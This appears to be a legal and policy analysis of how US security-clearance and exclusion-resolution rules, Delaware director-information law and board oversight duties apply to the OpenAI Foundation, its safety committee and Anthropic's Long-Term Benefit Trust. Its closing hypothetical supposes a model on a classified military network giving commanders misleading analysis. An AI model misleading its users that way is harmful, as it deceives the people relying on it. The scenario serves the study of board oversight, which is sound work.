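Not everyone in this category needs a clearance, however. The company lists its key management personnel, and for each person other than the three, the agency decides whether to require a clearance or let the company's board pass an exclusion resolution, which records that the person will not have access to classified information. DCSA's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2020) says directors other than the chair can typically be excluded, though the agency's local representative makes the final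 decision after looking at the corporation as a whole.

### The chair of the board

Published guidance on the chair is inconsistent. The 2020 handbook said the chair "must always be cleared", and that if the chairmanship rotates, each person must be cleared before taking a turn. Its template for exclusion resolutions had companies declare that Defense Department regulations made clearance mandatory for the chair, the senior management official and the facility security officer. But Part 117, published that December, lists the senior management official, the facility security officer and the insider threat official, and doesn't mention the chair. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's parallel rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, doesn't always require the chair to be cleared either.

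In its February 2024 briefing, DCSA still listed the chair among the people who need a clearance, or a majority of the directors if the board has no chair. As its source, it cited a paragraph of a manual that DoD (2018) issued to its own officials and last revised in December 2021, a year after Part 117 came out.

The two documents can be reconciled, because Part 117 lets the agency decide which officials beyond the three need clearances, and the Defense Department seems to have decided in advance that every chair does. The chair of a company under DCSA should therefore expect to need a clearance, even though the regulation alone doesn't require one. Another agency could decide differently. The manual also allows exceptions, but anyone requesting one must propose an alternative that gives substantially the same protection.

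The Defense Department may treat chairs differently because of their duties. According to the handbook, a chair rarely takes part in daily operations, but recruits the chief executive, sets company policies and makes the final decision when the board is deadlocked.

### Parent organisations

The rules also address companies that own cleared companies. Part 117 defines a parent as an entity that owns a majority of another's voting securities, meaning securities that currently entitle the holder to vote for directors. The agency processes the parent and subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent needs a facility clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

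Whether the parent needs a clearance depends mainly on where the classified work happens. ISOO, the office that oversees the system, sets out rules for agencies in its *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018). Under these rules, agencies normally clear the parent, but they may exclude it instead if the subsidiary will do all of the classified work. The two organisations then can't share classified information with each other.

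To exclude a parent company, the parent's and subsidiary's boards must each pass a resolution. In DCSA's 2020 templates, the parent promises that its officers and directors will not have access to the subsidiary's classified information, and declares that the subsidiary has authority to act "completely independent" of it in everything related to performing classified contracts. The parent still has to send DCSA its governance documents, its ownership details, a form about foreign interests and a list of its key people, including directors, with their citizenship. DCSA doesn't investigate the directors' backgrounds.

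### What is known about the two companies' classified work

OpenAI has at least agreed to do classified work. On 27 February 2026, Altman announced a deal to deploy the company's models on the Defense Department's classified network, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). The deal came after Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

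OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Defense Department's newer name) describes a cloud-only deployment. OpenAI runs its own safety controls with full discretion over them, and "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop".

That last phrase suggests that OpenAI has a facility clearance or is getting one, because under Part 117 a contractor's employees may not have access to classified information until the agency has found the contractor itself eligible. But an agency can also give an individual access directly, outside the contractor system, or the staff might work under another company's clearance. No public record of a facility clearance for OpenAI has come to light, but that means little, because federal regulations bar contractors from using a clearance for advertising or promotion.

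Anthropic worked on classified systems before OpenAI's deal. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies, including in a Palantir environment approved for secret information. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026) reports that Altman defended OpenAI's agreement by claiming it had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI deployments, "including Anthropic's". This shows that Claude ran in classified settings, but not that Anthropic held a facility clearance, because a cleared partner can install and operate a model on a classified network without the model's developer seeing any of the information users enter.

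Any duty the trustees have under Part 117 depends partly on whether Anthropic has classified work now. If a company no longer needs access to classified information, the agency may terminate its facility clearance, which would also end any duty Part 117 placed on the people who oversee the company.

### Applying the rules to the OpenAI Foundation

Suppose that OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company, holds a facility clearance. (The contracting party could be a subsidiary further down. The Pentagon's June 2025 announcement of an earlier $200 million agreement named OpenAI Public Sector LLC. In that case, the Group would be a parent in the chain as well.)

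On the most natural reading of Part 117, the Foundation is the Group's parent, so DCSA has to decide whether to clear it or exclude it. The Foundation has only a 26% stake, but the definition of a parent counts votes for directors rather than economic ownership, and the Foundation has those votes through its Class N stock.

Exclusion would be the usual outcome for the Foundation, since a charity that makes grants has no classified contracts to perform. But nine of its eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, which makes them officials of the cleared company itself. The agency would have to clear or exclude each of them by name, even if it excluded the Foundation. Whoever chairs the Group's board should expect to need a clearance, and that would include Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, if he also chairs the Group's.

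Only Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit solely on the Foundation's board, and the text is unclear about whether they need clearance. As directors of an excluded parent, they would not. But both serve on the Safety and Security Committee, whose powers over model releases and security measures closely resemble authority to decide issues affecting the Group's operations. The definition covers "entity officials", though, and it is unclear whether a member of a parent's committee who attends the subsidiary's board meetings as an observer is an official of the subsidiary.

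The committee's powers also make it harder to exclude the Foundation as a whole. The Foundation would have to declare that the Group acts completely independently of it on classified contracts, which would be hard to do truthfully if the committee can hold back a model the Pentagon is waiting for or require changes to one already on the classified network. The Foundation could perhaps give up the committee's authority over classified deployments, but it would then have no say over some of the most consequential uses of OpenAI's models, and the attorneys general might object that this breaches the conditions they set.

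Clearing the Foundation instead would be a considerable burden. It would have to employ its own facility security officer and insider threat official. Its senior management official would need a clearance, as would its chair under Defense Department practice. The other directors, including Kolter and Christiano, would again each need either a clearance or an exclusion. If the board wants to oversee military work, though, clearing the Foundation would at least give some directors a lawful way to see classified information.

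DCSA may have already settled these questions. If OpenAI went through the process in 2026, the agency will have asked for the Foundation's governance documents and made a decision about the Foundation, but neither DCSA nor OpenAI has published one.

### Applying the rules to the Long-Term Benefit Trust

It is less clear how the rules apply to the Trust, because it elects directors but manages nothing. If Anthropic holds or seeks a facility clearance, the directors the Trust elects would be key management personnel like any others, and DCSA would clear or exclude them regardless of who elected them. If Anthropic's board had no chair, DCSA would want a majority of its seven members cleared. The Trust elects only three, so the company could reach a majority by clearing the other four.

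The trustees' position depends partly on whether the Trust counts as a parent. The Trust elects three of the seven directors through its Class T share, which is less than a majority on a simple count, but Part 117 has no instructions for counting when different classes of stock elect different directors. Anthropic's status as a "controlled company" suggests that the Trust is a parent, because Nasdaq reserves that status for companies where a single holder or group has more than half of the voting power for the election of directors. It would be awkward for Anthropic to tell investors that the Trust controls it and tell DCSA that the Trust isn't a parent, although the two definitions are worded differently.

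If the Trust is a parent, DCSA could exclude it as it excludes holding companies. The declaration of independence should be easier to make at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because the trustees cannot stop the release of a model or approve Anthropic's security measures.

If the Trust isn't a parent, it is a shareholder with unusual rights. DCSA advised in 2020 that shareholders don't typically need clearances, but may if they have "significant control or authority" over the cleared corporation. The handbook describes an ordinary shareholder as someone who has no right to take part in management, is connected to it through the board, and can remove directors or decline to re-elect them. That description fits the Trust quite well, but the Trust has far more power to choose and remove directors than most shareholders do.

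The trustees might also be key management personnel as individuals, since a person who picks three directors surely has indirect influence over how the company runs. But they are not "entity officials" of Anthropic in any ordinary sense, and ISOO's 2018 directive defines key management personnel more narrowly still, referring to "other entity employees". The same directive treats the ability to influence the election of even one board member as a way for a foreign interest to control a company, so one could argue that the government regards the power to appoint directors as power over the company. But the drafters put that language in the test for foreign influence and not in the definition of key management personnel, which suggests that they did not mean to require vetting for everyone who elects directors.

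Universities are the nearest comparison, because many hold facility clearances and have boards of trustees. Under the handbook, some or all of a university's trustees can be excluded, depending on their authority, but the chair or a quorum may need clearances. But a university's trustees govern it, so they are more like Anthropic's directors than like the members of the Trust.

DCSA would most likely ask for the Trust's governing documents and its members' names and citizenship, and then not require the trustees to be cleared. This is an inference from the rules for ordinary shareholders and parent companies, and no published decision about a similar trust confirms it. The Trust would have a weaker case for avoiding clearances if its members began receiving briefings on Anthropic's government work, because a person who needs access to classified information can't be excluded from it.

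### Vetting without a classified contract

Agencies can also clear people outside Part 117, which leaves them free to give classified information to any individual they designate, under the separate executive orders on access. If an intelligence agency wanted to warn the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, about a foreign attempt to steal Claude's weights, it could clear him for that purpose even if Anthropic had no facility clearance. But the agency would have to initiate this, and it would decide how much to share.

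The Department of Homeland Security also runs a programme that shares classified information about cyber threats with employees of companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. ISOO's directive restricts the programme to companies that have no other classified contracts and don't need to store classified material. OpenAI would probably be ineligible because of its Pentagon deal. Anthropic might fit better if it no longer does classified work, but it would have to count as critical infrastructure. The programme is also meant for employees, and the trustees are not Anthropic employees.

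Congress and the Pentagon have been extending some security requirements to unclassified work. A proposed defence procurement rule, published on 7 May 2026, would require contractors to deal with foreign ownership, control or influence on unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, according to *How FOCI Boards Work*, a guide by ISI, which sells security services to contractors. On classified work, companies that sign agreements to limit foreign influence must have a permanent security committee of the board. A similar arrangement for unclassified work could affect who sits on an AI company's board and what they do there.

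However, the proposal is aimed at foreign influence and wouldn't lead to background checks on directors in general. The law behind it, section 847 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2020, also exempts commercial products and services unless a senior official decides that a contract poses a security risk. An ordinary subscription to ChatGPT or Claude would presumably be exempt, but a model adapted for military use might not be.

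The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 deals with AI more directly. It directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI systems it buys, which would bind companies through their defence contracts. Neither measure would cover the Foundation's directors or the trustees of a company that sold nothing to the military, however dangerous its models were.

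## Can an exclusion resolution wall off a director or trustee from classified matters?

Most of the outside directors and trustees at OpenAI and Anthropic could probably avoid needing a clearance if the right board passed an exclusion resolution. The resolution is about a page of standard text with a list of names, and some organisations that do classified work adopt one every year or two. It can keep a named person away from classified information. But it is also a formal statement that the person has no power to harm the classified work, and that is harder to reconcile with the powers held by OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's trust.

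### What the standard text commits an organisation to

Part 117, the federal rule on contractors' clearances, gives the wording for an exclusion resolution. The organisation affirms that the named person "will not require" access to classified information, "will not have" it, and can be "effectively and formally excluded" from it, according to the text on eCFR. Any one of these claims can be false on its own. A director whose duties include reviewing a classified test does require access, even if she is willing to leave the room. To exclude her effectively, the company has to hold its classified discussions and keep its classified papers where she has no access to them.

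The organisation also affirms that the person doesn't "occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" its policies or practices in performing classified contracts. It could keep almost anyone away from classified papers by locking them up, but to make this further statement truthfully, it has to look at what the person can decide.

A variant of the text covers people with a lower clearance than the company's. A director cleared to Secret, on the board of a company cleared to Top Secret, could read Secret material and would be excluded only from anything classified higher. The company would still have to make the statement about influence, but only for its Top Secret contracts.

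The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 95.18 Key personnel* (1997) has nearly the same requirements for organisations that do classified nuclear work. It covers "regents, or trustees" as well as officers and directors, and the organisation must designate each of them by name. But it lists trustees alongside other people who run the organisation, as a university's trustees do, so the word alone doesn't extend the rule to Anthropic's trustees, who belong to a separate body.

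The statement about influence has become stricter, at least on paper. A March 2020 DCSA template had companies declare that excluded people "shall not affect adversely" the company's policies or practices, which a powerful director could satisfy by holding back. Part 117, published nine months later, has a statement about the position itself, so its truth doesn't depend on what the director chooses to do. Two university systems used the Part 117 wording in resolutions they passed in July 2026.

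### Who adopts it, and who can't be excluded

The organisation's governing board adopts the resolution, documents it and sends the agency a copy. Under DCSA's template, an officer certifies that the board passed it at a properly called meeting with a quorum, and the local field office receives two signed and sealed copies. The excluded person signs nothing, and Part 117 doesn't require their consent.

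If DCSA decided that the trustees were individually among Anthropic's key management personnel, Anthropic's directors, including some chosen by the Trust, would vote on whether to exclude them. This arrangement is odd, but the trustees would lose little if excluded, since they have no right to classified information anyway.

A board can't exclude the three officials who must always hold clearances, or anyone else who needs access to classified information. Under the DoD manual for clearance officials, it also can't exclude anyone, including a shareholder, whom the agency finds to be "exercising management authorities" over the facility.

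The Defense Department also expects the chair of a company's board to hold a clearance, but a new chair may not have one yet. The University of California, which holds facility clearances from both the Defense and Energy departments, handles this with a temporary exclusion. In July 2024 its regents considered a resolution to exclude their new chair, Janet Reilly, until she received her clearance. According to the minutes in the University of California Regents' *Governance Committee* (2024), the regents' secretary introduced it as a standard resolution and Reilly abstained. The committee completed this and its other business in five minutes.

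The University of California combines a temporary exclusion with a limit on what the excluded person may do. *Regents Policy 1600* (2012) applies to seven posts, including the chair and the state's governor. Anyone who takes up one of these posts without a clearance may not take part in any decision about protecting classified information until they receive one.

### Two boards that excluded ordinary members

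The University of California Regents' *Resolution to Exclude Regents from Access to Federal Classified Information* (2026) names six regents. It contains little more than the Part 117 wording and the list of names, and it does not bar those regents from taking part in decisions. The full board approved it on 15 July 2026 with twelve votes in favour, including those of five of the six excluded regents.

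Six days earlier, the Montana Board of Regents' *Exclusion Resolution* (2026) had gone further by covering the entire board that governs the state's university system. Its ten entries include the chair, the vice chair, Governor Greg Gianforte, and a student regent whose name was still "to be determined". Instead, the University of Montana's president, security officer and insider threat official hold clearances or apply for them.

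Montana's resolution excludes the chair permanently, which the Defense Department's practice for corporations wouldn't normally allow. DCSA is more flexible with universities, where it judges board members by their authority. No public record shows whether DCSA accepted this resolution. But the Montana Board of Regents' *Request for Authorization to Exclude Certain Officers/Directors from Personnel Security Clearance* (2024) came less than twenty months after a similar resolution, so DCSA probably hasn't objected to the approach.

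These boards oversee large institutions where classified research is a small part of the work, so a regent can serve for years without needing to know about it. The same is probably true of an Anthropic trustee, but less obviously true of someone who reviews the safety of a model the military wants to use.

### What happens when membership changes

A board needs a new resolution when someone joins who isn't on the old list. For example, one came before the University of California Regents (2012) in November 2012, and more followed in at least 2015, 2019, 2021, 2024 and 2026.

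How often Anthropic would need a new exclusion resolution for its trustees, who serve one-year terms, would depend on what DCSA counted as a change. The standard text identifies a person by name and position. A re-elected trustee keeps both, so re-election alone shouldn't require a new resolution, but each new trustee would. At least three people (Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Ben Bernanke) have joined since Anthropic described the original five-member Trust in 2023, so it would have needed about one resolution a year. The planned fifth trustee would require another.

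DCSA might instead treat every term as a new appointment. Anthropic's board could then renew all five exclusions in a single yearly vote. If it voted each time a term ended, it could need five votes a year, because the terms probably end at different times (Cuéllar joined in January 2026 and Bernanke in July). Even five votes would be a small burden if they went as quickly as the University of California's.

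OpenAI's directors have no fixed terms, but the arrivals of July and September 2026 might have required two updates in three months.

Montana's regents tried to avoid the repetition by making every future member subject to their resolution. This fits Part 117 poorly, because the form has a space for each person's name and position. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule explicitly requires names, so listing a student regent as "to be determined" wouldn't satisfy it. An agency that read Part 117 the same way would want an updated list whenever someone joined.

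### Excluding a whole parent organisation

A whole organisation above the cleared company can be excluded from classified information. Under the DoD manual, a corporation's parent is excluded by default unless the parent itself has a legitimate need for classified information. DCSA's template resolution for the parent covers "its officers and directors, as such", without listing them.

This would be simpler for the Trust if DCSA decided the Trust was Anthropic's parent, because one resolution would cover each new trustee from the day they joined. The Trust would have to report changes that could affect Anthropic's clearance, normally to Anthropic's facility security officer. Appointing a trustee who worked for a foreign government would presumably count as one.

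The words "as such" matter more at OpenAI, where most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board. The words limit the exclusion to a person's role at the parent, so someone could be excluded as a director of the Foundation and still hold a clearance as a director of the Group. She would still know what she had read at the Group when she voted at the Foundation, even if the law separates the two roles.

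The harder part of the parent's resolution is its declaration that the subsidiary can act "completely independent" of the parent on classified contracts. OpenAI's safety committee puts that independence in doubt. OpenAI may have a partial way around this, because the company named in its 2025 Pentagon agreement was OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and DCSA has a different template for an organisation that owns a limited liability company (LLC). That template declares the LLC independent only in its responsibility to safeguard information and doesn't mention performing contracts.

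If the LLC held the clearance, OpenAI could try to exclude both the Group and the Foundation above it. The declaration would be easier to make, since a committee can hold back a model for safety testing without interfering with how the LLC guards classified papers. But OpenAI would have to convince DCSA that the LLC actually ran its own security. DCSA might also ask the Group and the Foundation for the broader corporate wording.

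### How officials seem to read "adversely affect"

Part 117 defines "adverse information" as information that reflects badly on a cleared employee, but it does not define "adversely affect". The best evidence of what that phrase means is how officials decide whom to exclude.

The Defense Department's manual separates people who exercise management authority over a facility, whom DCSA clears, from other key personnel, whom it excludes if they need no access and aren't in a position to do harm. DCSA's handbook applies this distinction to particular jobs:

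- General partners run a partnership's business and must have clearances. Limited partners only invest in it and can generally be excluded.
- Managers of an LLC almost always need a clearance. Its members, who choose the managers, generally don't need one just because they own a share.
- A corporation's treasurer, secretary and vice presidents can usually be excluded, since they report to someone above them.
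- Directors other than the chair can usually be excluded, even though they choose the chief executive and set the company's direction.

The treatment of directors is the most helpful for oversight bodies. Every director has some power over company policy. If that alone made the statement untrue, no company could exclude any director, and the template for excluding them would be useless. DCSA must therefore mean something narrower than general influence.

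Montana's resolution opens by describing the regents as having "full authority and control" over the university system and ends by declaring that none of them is in a position to adversely affect classified work. Read broadly, the two passages contradict each other.

The passages are consistent if "adversely" means harm to the contract or to the secrets, not ordinary supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's text for people excluded only from higher-level information suggests the same reading, since its concern is the organisation's practices "in the protection of classified information". The passages are also consistent if the statement is about each person individually, because one regent among ten can't decide anything alone. Neither reading is explicit in the Part 117 text, and Montana's regents may have copied the form without thinking about it. The short explanation in the Montana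 Board of Regents' *Request For Authorization to Exclude Certain Officers and Directors* (2026) covers access but not influence.

Even if the phrase means harm to contracts, the text is about what a position "would enable" someone to do. A director who only ever asks sensible questions might still be able to wreck a contract if a foreign government blackmailed her, and presumably the rule exists partly for such cases. So to defend the statement, a company has to show that its overseers' power is too limited, or too far from the classified work, to do much damage, and not just that they mean well.

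### Is the statement true of Anthropic's trustees?

The case against relying on an exclusion resolution for trustees starts from the Trust's purpose, which is to shape what Anthropic does by choosing its directors. If the trustees came to believe that a classified contract was dangerous, they could replace the three directors they elect with people who promised to obstruct it. A hostile government that controlled enough trustees could try the same thing for worse reasons.

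But a trustee could affect the contract only through several other people. A single trustee can't replace anyone without support from colleagues. Three directors aren't a majority of a seven-member board, and once elected they owe their duties to the company. The board would then have to instruct managers, who would still be bound by the contract and by federal security rules. If the board decided to stop doing classified work, it would be choosing which contracts to have, as any contractor may, rather than damaging how the company carries them out.

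DCSA doesn't usually require an LLC's members to hold clearances just because they choose its managers. This also helps the case for not requiring them of trustees, since the Trust chooses directors in much the same way.

An older rule for foreign-owned contractors suggests that trustees may need clearances instead of exclusion. Under a voting trust, a foreign owner transfers its shares to American trustees so that it can't direct the company's classified work. *Field Operations*, from the Defense Security Service (DCSA's predecessor), required these trustees to be "completely disinterested" and to hold clearances at the company's level. Anthropic's trustees also use voting stock to choose directors, and the company describes them as financially disinterested.

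The resemblance is real but doesn't settle the question. When the government accepted voting trusts as a safeguard, it wanted trustees who could exercise "management prerogatives" in place of the foreign owner. Anthropic's trustees don't replace anyone or manage the company. Anthropic could probably make the statement honestly about each of them, provided DCSA knew exactly what the Trust can do.

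### Is it true of OpenAI's safety committee?

The committee is a harder case because it can stop a model's release without electing anybody. If the Pentagon were waiting for a new model on its classified network and the committee held the model back for two months of tests, that would delay the contract. The government might well call the delay adverse, even if the committee was right to hold the model back.

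OpenAI would have a good answer to this, since by its own account the Pentagon agreement leaves it full discretion over its safety controls. If the contract allows the company to withhold an unsafe model, a committee that does so is using a right under the contract and isn't harming the company's performance of it, though the Pentagon may have to wait for the model.

That answer works less well for the committee's right to approve the Group's security actions. Read literally, that right could extend to the measures that protect a classified deployment. A member acting in bad faith might oppose a necessary safeguard or push for a weaker one, and even the narrowest reading of "adversely affect" seems to cover that kind of harm.

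None of the committee's four members can act alone, which helps if OpenAI wants to exclude one or two of them. It helps much less if OpenAI wants to exclude all four, since together they hold the committee's full power. It doesn't help at all with a resolution excluding the Foundation as a body, because the committee belongs to the Foundation.

The University of California Regents worded the statement more carefully. In their 2024 resolution, they declared that the chair of the board had no harmful position "as a consequence of this Resolution", without claiming that she was unimportant. They relied on a policy that kept her out of decisions about protecting classified information, and this limit on her authority made the declaration plausible.

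OpenAI could similarly bar excluded committee members from decisions about how the Group protects classified information, while leaving them free to stop a model based on unclassified evidence. The committee would keep far more authority than if classified deployments were removed from its oversight altogether. Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, would be an obvious candidate for a clearance, so that at least one member could handle the classified matters the others could not. OpenAI should consult the two attorneys general first.

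Whatever it decided, OpenAI would be wise to send DCSA the committee's charter along with any resolution. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency on an important matter is a crime. OpenAI could much more easily show that it had only disagreed honestly about an undefined phrase, which is not a crime, if DCSA had all the facts when it agreed to the exclusion. No public record shows whether DCSA has considered the phrase for either the committee or the Trust.

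### What exclusion leaves open

An exclusion resolution is a substitute for vetting. DCSA doesn't require a Social Security number for people whom a company excludes, though it would need one to run an ordinary background check. An excluded director could have heavy debts or an undisclosed relationship with a foreign official, and the resolution would still be valid. DCSA's acceptance of a director's exclusion is therefore not a sign that the government trusts her.

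The resolution also applies only to classified information that the government has disclosed to the organisation, so it doesn't limit access to the company's own secrets. Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, could be excluded from every classified document at OpenAI and still keep his right to the safety and security information that the Group's directors receive. An excluded director could also read a memo like Leopold Aschenbrenner's on OpenAI's weak security, because it would not be classified.

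## Can a board oversee work that some of its members may not see?

Directors whom a board has excluded from classified information are still responsible for the whole company, including the part they may not see. Large defence contractors therefore have a committee of directors with clearances oversee their classified programmes. This lets someone outside management read the files, but it also gives more power to the directors whom the government has approved. That is a bigger drawback at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the outsiders were chosen because they are supposed to be independent.

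### What a director may normally see

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations. A director's right to inspect the books comes from section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, and it is broader than a stockholder's. A director with a proper purpose has "virtually unfettered" access, according to Manwaring (2016), in *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?*

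One of the main cases on this right involves Morgans Hotel Group. In March 2013 a lawyer for the company told Jason Kalisman, one of its directors, that it was not considering any deal. Days later he received an email calling a board meeting for the next day, with eleven attachments totaling almost 400 pages. His colleagues wanted to transfer a Miami Beach hotel and a subsidiary to investors another director controlled. Kalisman voted against the deal, sued, and asked for the legal advice the board had received.

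Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, largely agreed with him. A company can't choose which directors to inform, and the right extends even to privileged legal advice. Laster recognised three limits on access to that advice:

- The director may have agreed to a restriction in advance.
- The board may set up a special committee openly, with the excluded director's knowledge, and the committee may then protect its discussions with its own lawyers.
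- The board may withhold advice once the director and the company are so clearly at odds that he can't expect its lawyers to be acting for him.

In a later dispute, the same court gave directors tied to a controlling stockholder most of the information they wanted, but not a special committee's exchanges with its own lawyers, as the National Law Review's *Delaware Chancery Reiterates Directors Right to Access Corporation Information* explains. How much a committee must tell the rest of the board is unsettled, according to Laster, who thought the answer would probably depend on the facts.

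Laster's list doesn't include distrust of a director. When Morgans argued that Kalisman would misuse the information, Laster replied that such a fear doesn't justify refusing a director, since the company can sue him if he does misuse it. Concrete evidence of misuse might justify a refusal. So OpenAI or Anthropic probably couldn't keep its own secrets from a sitting director merely because nobody had vetted him. If they want to make access conditional on vetting, they should get each director's agreement before the appointment.

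A director's right to information also has practical limits. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* summarises *Chammas v. NavLink*, a 2016 case in which the court distinguished a company's books and records from run-of-the-mill daily exchanges. A director who wants to check engineers' chat messages for early warnings might not be able to get the messages through this right.

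None of this gives a director access to classified information. A Delaware judge can order a company to open its records, but can't grant a clearance or decide that someone has a need to know.

### Does California give OpenAI's directors more?

On paper, California's rule for charities is stronger. Section 6334 of its Corporations Code gives every director an "absolute right" to inspect and copy all of the corporation's records at any reasonable time, as reproduced in Justia's *California Corporations Code Section 6334* (2011). Counsel Stack's *California § 6334* (2026) begins the same way.

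The section probably doesn't cover the OpenAI Foundation, because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. The section is in the part of the code on nonprofit public benefit corporations, and it doesn't mention corporations from other states. Nonprofit Law Blog's *California* describes the right as one held by directors of California nonprofits. By contrast, section 1602, the equivalent for business corporations, expressly covers an out-of-state corporation with its main executive office in California, as Public.Law's *CA Corp Code Section 1602* shows. This difference suggests that legislators didn't intend the nonprofit section to cover out-of-state corporations.

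Even if section 6334 did apply, it would let Zico Kolter demand only the Foundation's files, not those of the Group, which builds the models. Section 6334 covers the records of the corporation on whose board the director sits, whereas section 1602 also covers that corporation's subsidiaries.

Delaware's courts would probably apply Delaware law, not Section 1602, to an inspection by a director of OpenAI Group or Anthropic, even though both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco and so seem to fall under the section. In 2020 Laster ruled, in a case about the e-cigarette maker Juul, that Delaware law governs a stockholder's inspection of a Delaware company based in California. California's right also has exceptions, although it sounds absolute, as Birnberg (2023) points out in *Give the Corporate Director a Serpent Deflector*.

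### What Anthropic's trustees may see

Anthropic's trustees aren't directors, so they can't use a director's right to inspect company records. According to the law firm Katten, a Delaware court applied this limit strictly when it refused inspection to a man who held no stock and said a company had presented him as a director without his knowledge.

The Trust holds a share of Anthropic's stock, so it could try to obtain documents as a stockholder. Delaware narrowed that right in 2025 by specifying which core documents a company must produce. A company may now also put reasonable limits on how a stockholder uses and shares those documents, according to Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025). Zeberkiewicz helped draft the changes.

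The trustees' best source of access is a contract that lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the Trust's design, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The contract puts the trustees in a much stronger position than the right to advance notice would by itself.

But the agreement lets Anthropic withhold information to protect customer confidentiality, for example, or where a request would involve clearly unreasonable expense. If the customer were the Pentagon, the confidentiality exception could cover much of what trustees might ask about a military deployment, including details that aren't classified. These were the terms in 2023, and Anthropic may have changed them since.

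The Trust could also claim access to the information its elected directors receive. Laster noted that a stockholder can generally see what a director sees when everyone understands that the director represents that stockholder. But the directors the Trust elects owe their duties to Anthropic and its mission, and Anthropic doesn't present them as the Trust's agents.

### The duty to oversee

Directors of Delaware corporations must also try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to the board. The Court of Chancery said this in the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a healthcare company that had paid doctors illegally for referrals. Under later decisions, directors also can't knowingly ignore the warnings the system produces. Stockholders rarely win these cases, because they have to show bad faith and not just poor judgement.

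*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding for a company's central risks. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the stockholder who sued, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, although managers had received worrying test results. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that government inspectors had visited its plants, but the court did not accept this as evidence that the board itself was monitoring safety.

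Model safety is surely as central to a company that sells AI models as preventing listeria is to an ice-cream maker. By the same reasoning, the directors of an AI company with a classified contract shouldn't assume that the Pentagon is doing their monitoring.

An excluded director can still meet this duty. *Caremark* requires a working system but doesn't require every director to read every file, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and board committees. She can vote to create a committee of cleared directors, check that it meets and has competent advisers, and ask for regular unclassified reports. But her reliance has to be reasonable. If the committee stopped meeting, or its cleared members resigned without explanation, she could see that warning sign without a clearance and would have to act on it.

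### How defence contractors do it

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, has a Classified Business and Security Committee. According to the company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), five of its ten directors were on the committee in March 2026, all of them independent and with the appropriate clearances. Joseph Dunford, a retired general, was the chair until that year's annual meeting. The other members were John Aquilino, a retired admiral; Heather Wilson, a former Air Force secretary; and John Donovan and Patricia Yarrington, who had careers in business.

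The committee oversees the operational and financial risks of classified programmes, how those programmes fit the company's strategy, and the security of staff, sites and data. It met three times in 2025, while the full board met six times. At least one member must also belong to the audit committee, so that someone who checks the accounts can see what the classified programmes cost. Yarrington, who chairs the audit committee, fills that role. The full board keeps primary oversight of cybersecurity and AI, except for the classified parts.

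Lockheed Martin's *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* requires the committee to report everything it does to the next board meeting, "subject at all times to security classification level". The board can generally revise the committee's decisions, so directors can overturn a decision even if they are not allowed to hear the reasons for it.

The financial results of classified work are easier to report than the reasons behind them. Lockheed Martin (2026) disclosed $1.7 billion of losses on classified programmes in the last quarter of 2024, and a director without a clearance can ask hard questions about a loss of that size without knowing what the programmes are for. Cubic, a defence-technology company, has a committee with a similar job, and management briefs it on particular classified projects that carry significant performance, financial or reputational risks.

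### A hypothetical vote

Suppose an AI company has nine directors, three of whom hold security clearances. Its model runs on a classified military network. The government tells the company in a classified report that the model has given commanders misleading analysis, and the board has to decide whether to halt the deployment.

The three can read the report if the agency agrees that each of them needs to know what is in it. They would read it in an approved room and leave their notes there. The other six can't read it, whatever their rights under Delaware law.

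The six can still learn quite a lot. The company can show them its own unclassified tests of the model and any unclassified contract terms on suspending service. The three can probably tell them that they have read a serious report and recommend a halt, but they can't decide for themselves which details are safe to share. A cleared security officer or the agency should check the wording first, because unclassified facts can become classified when combined.

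Under Delaware's default rules, five of the nine directors make a quorum, and a motion needs a majority of those present. If all nine attend, halting the deployment takes five votes. The six who know less can't leave the meeting and let the other three decide, because three directors aren't a quorum unless the bylaws lower the requirement to a third of the board, the legal minimum.

The board could instead delegate the decision to the three as a committee, where two votes are enough. The table compares the outcomes.

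| The three cleared directors | The other six | Full board | Committee of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All want to halt | All follow them | Halts, 9–0 | Halts, 3–0 |
| All want to halt | All vote to continue | Continues, 6–3 | Halts, 3–0 |
| Two want to halt, one to continue | All abstain | Continues, with two votes of the five needed | Halts, 2–1 |
| One wants to halt, two to continue | All vote to halt | Halts, 7–2 | Continues, 2–1 |

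When the six abstain, they may think they are leaving the matter to better-informed colleagues, but they are in effect voting to continue. If the company's rules required board approval for the deployment to continue, the same abstentions would stop it.

Delegation doesn't always favour caution either. In the last row, it takes away the votes of the six, who might have good unclassified reasons to halt, such as a flaw the company found in its own laboratory.

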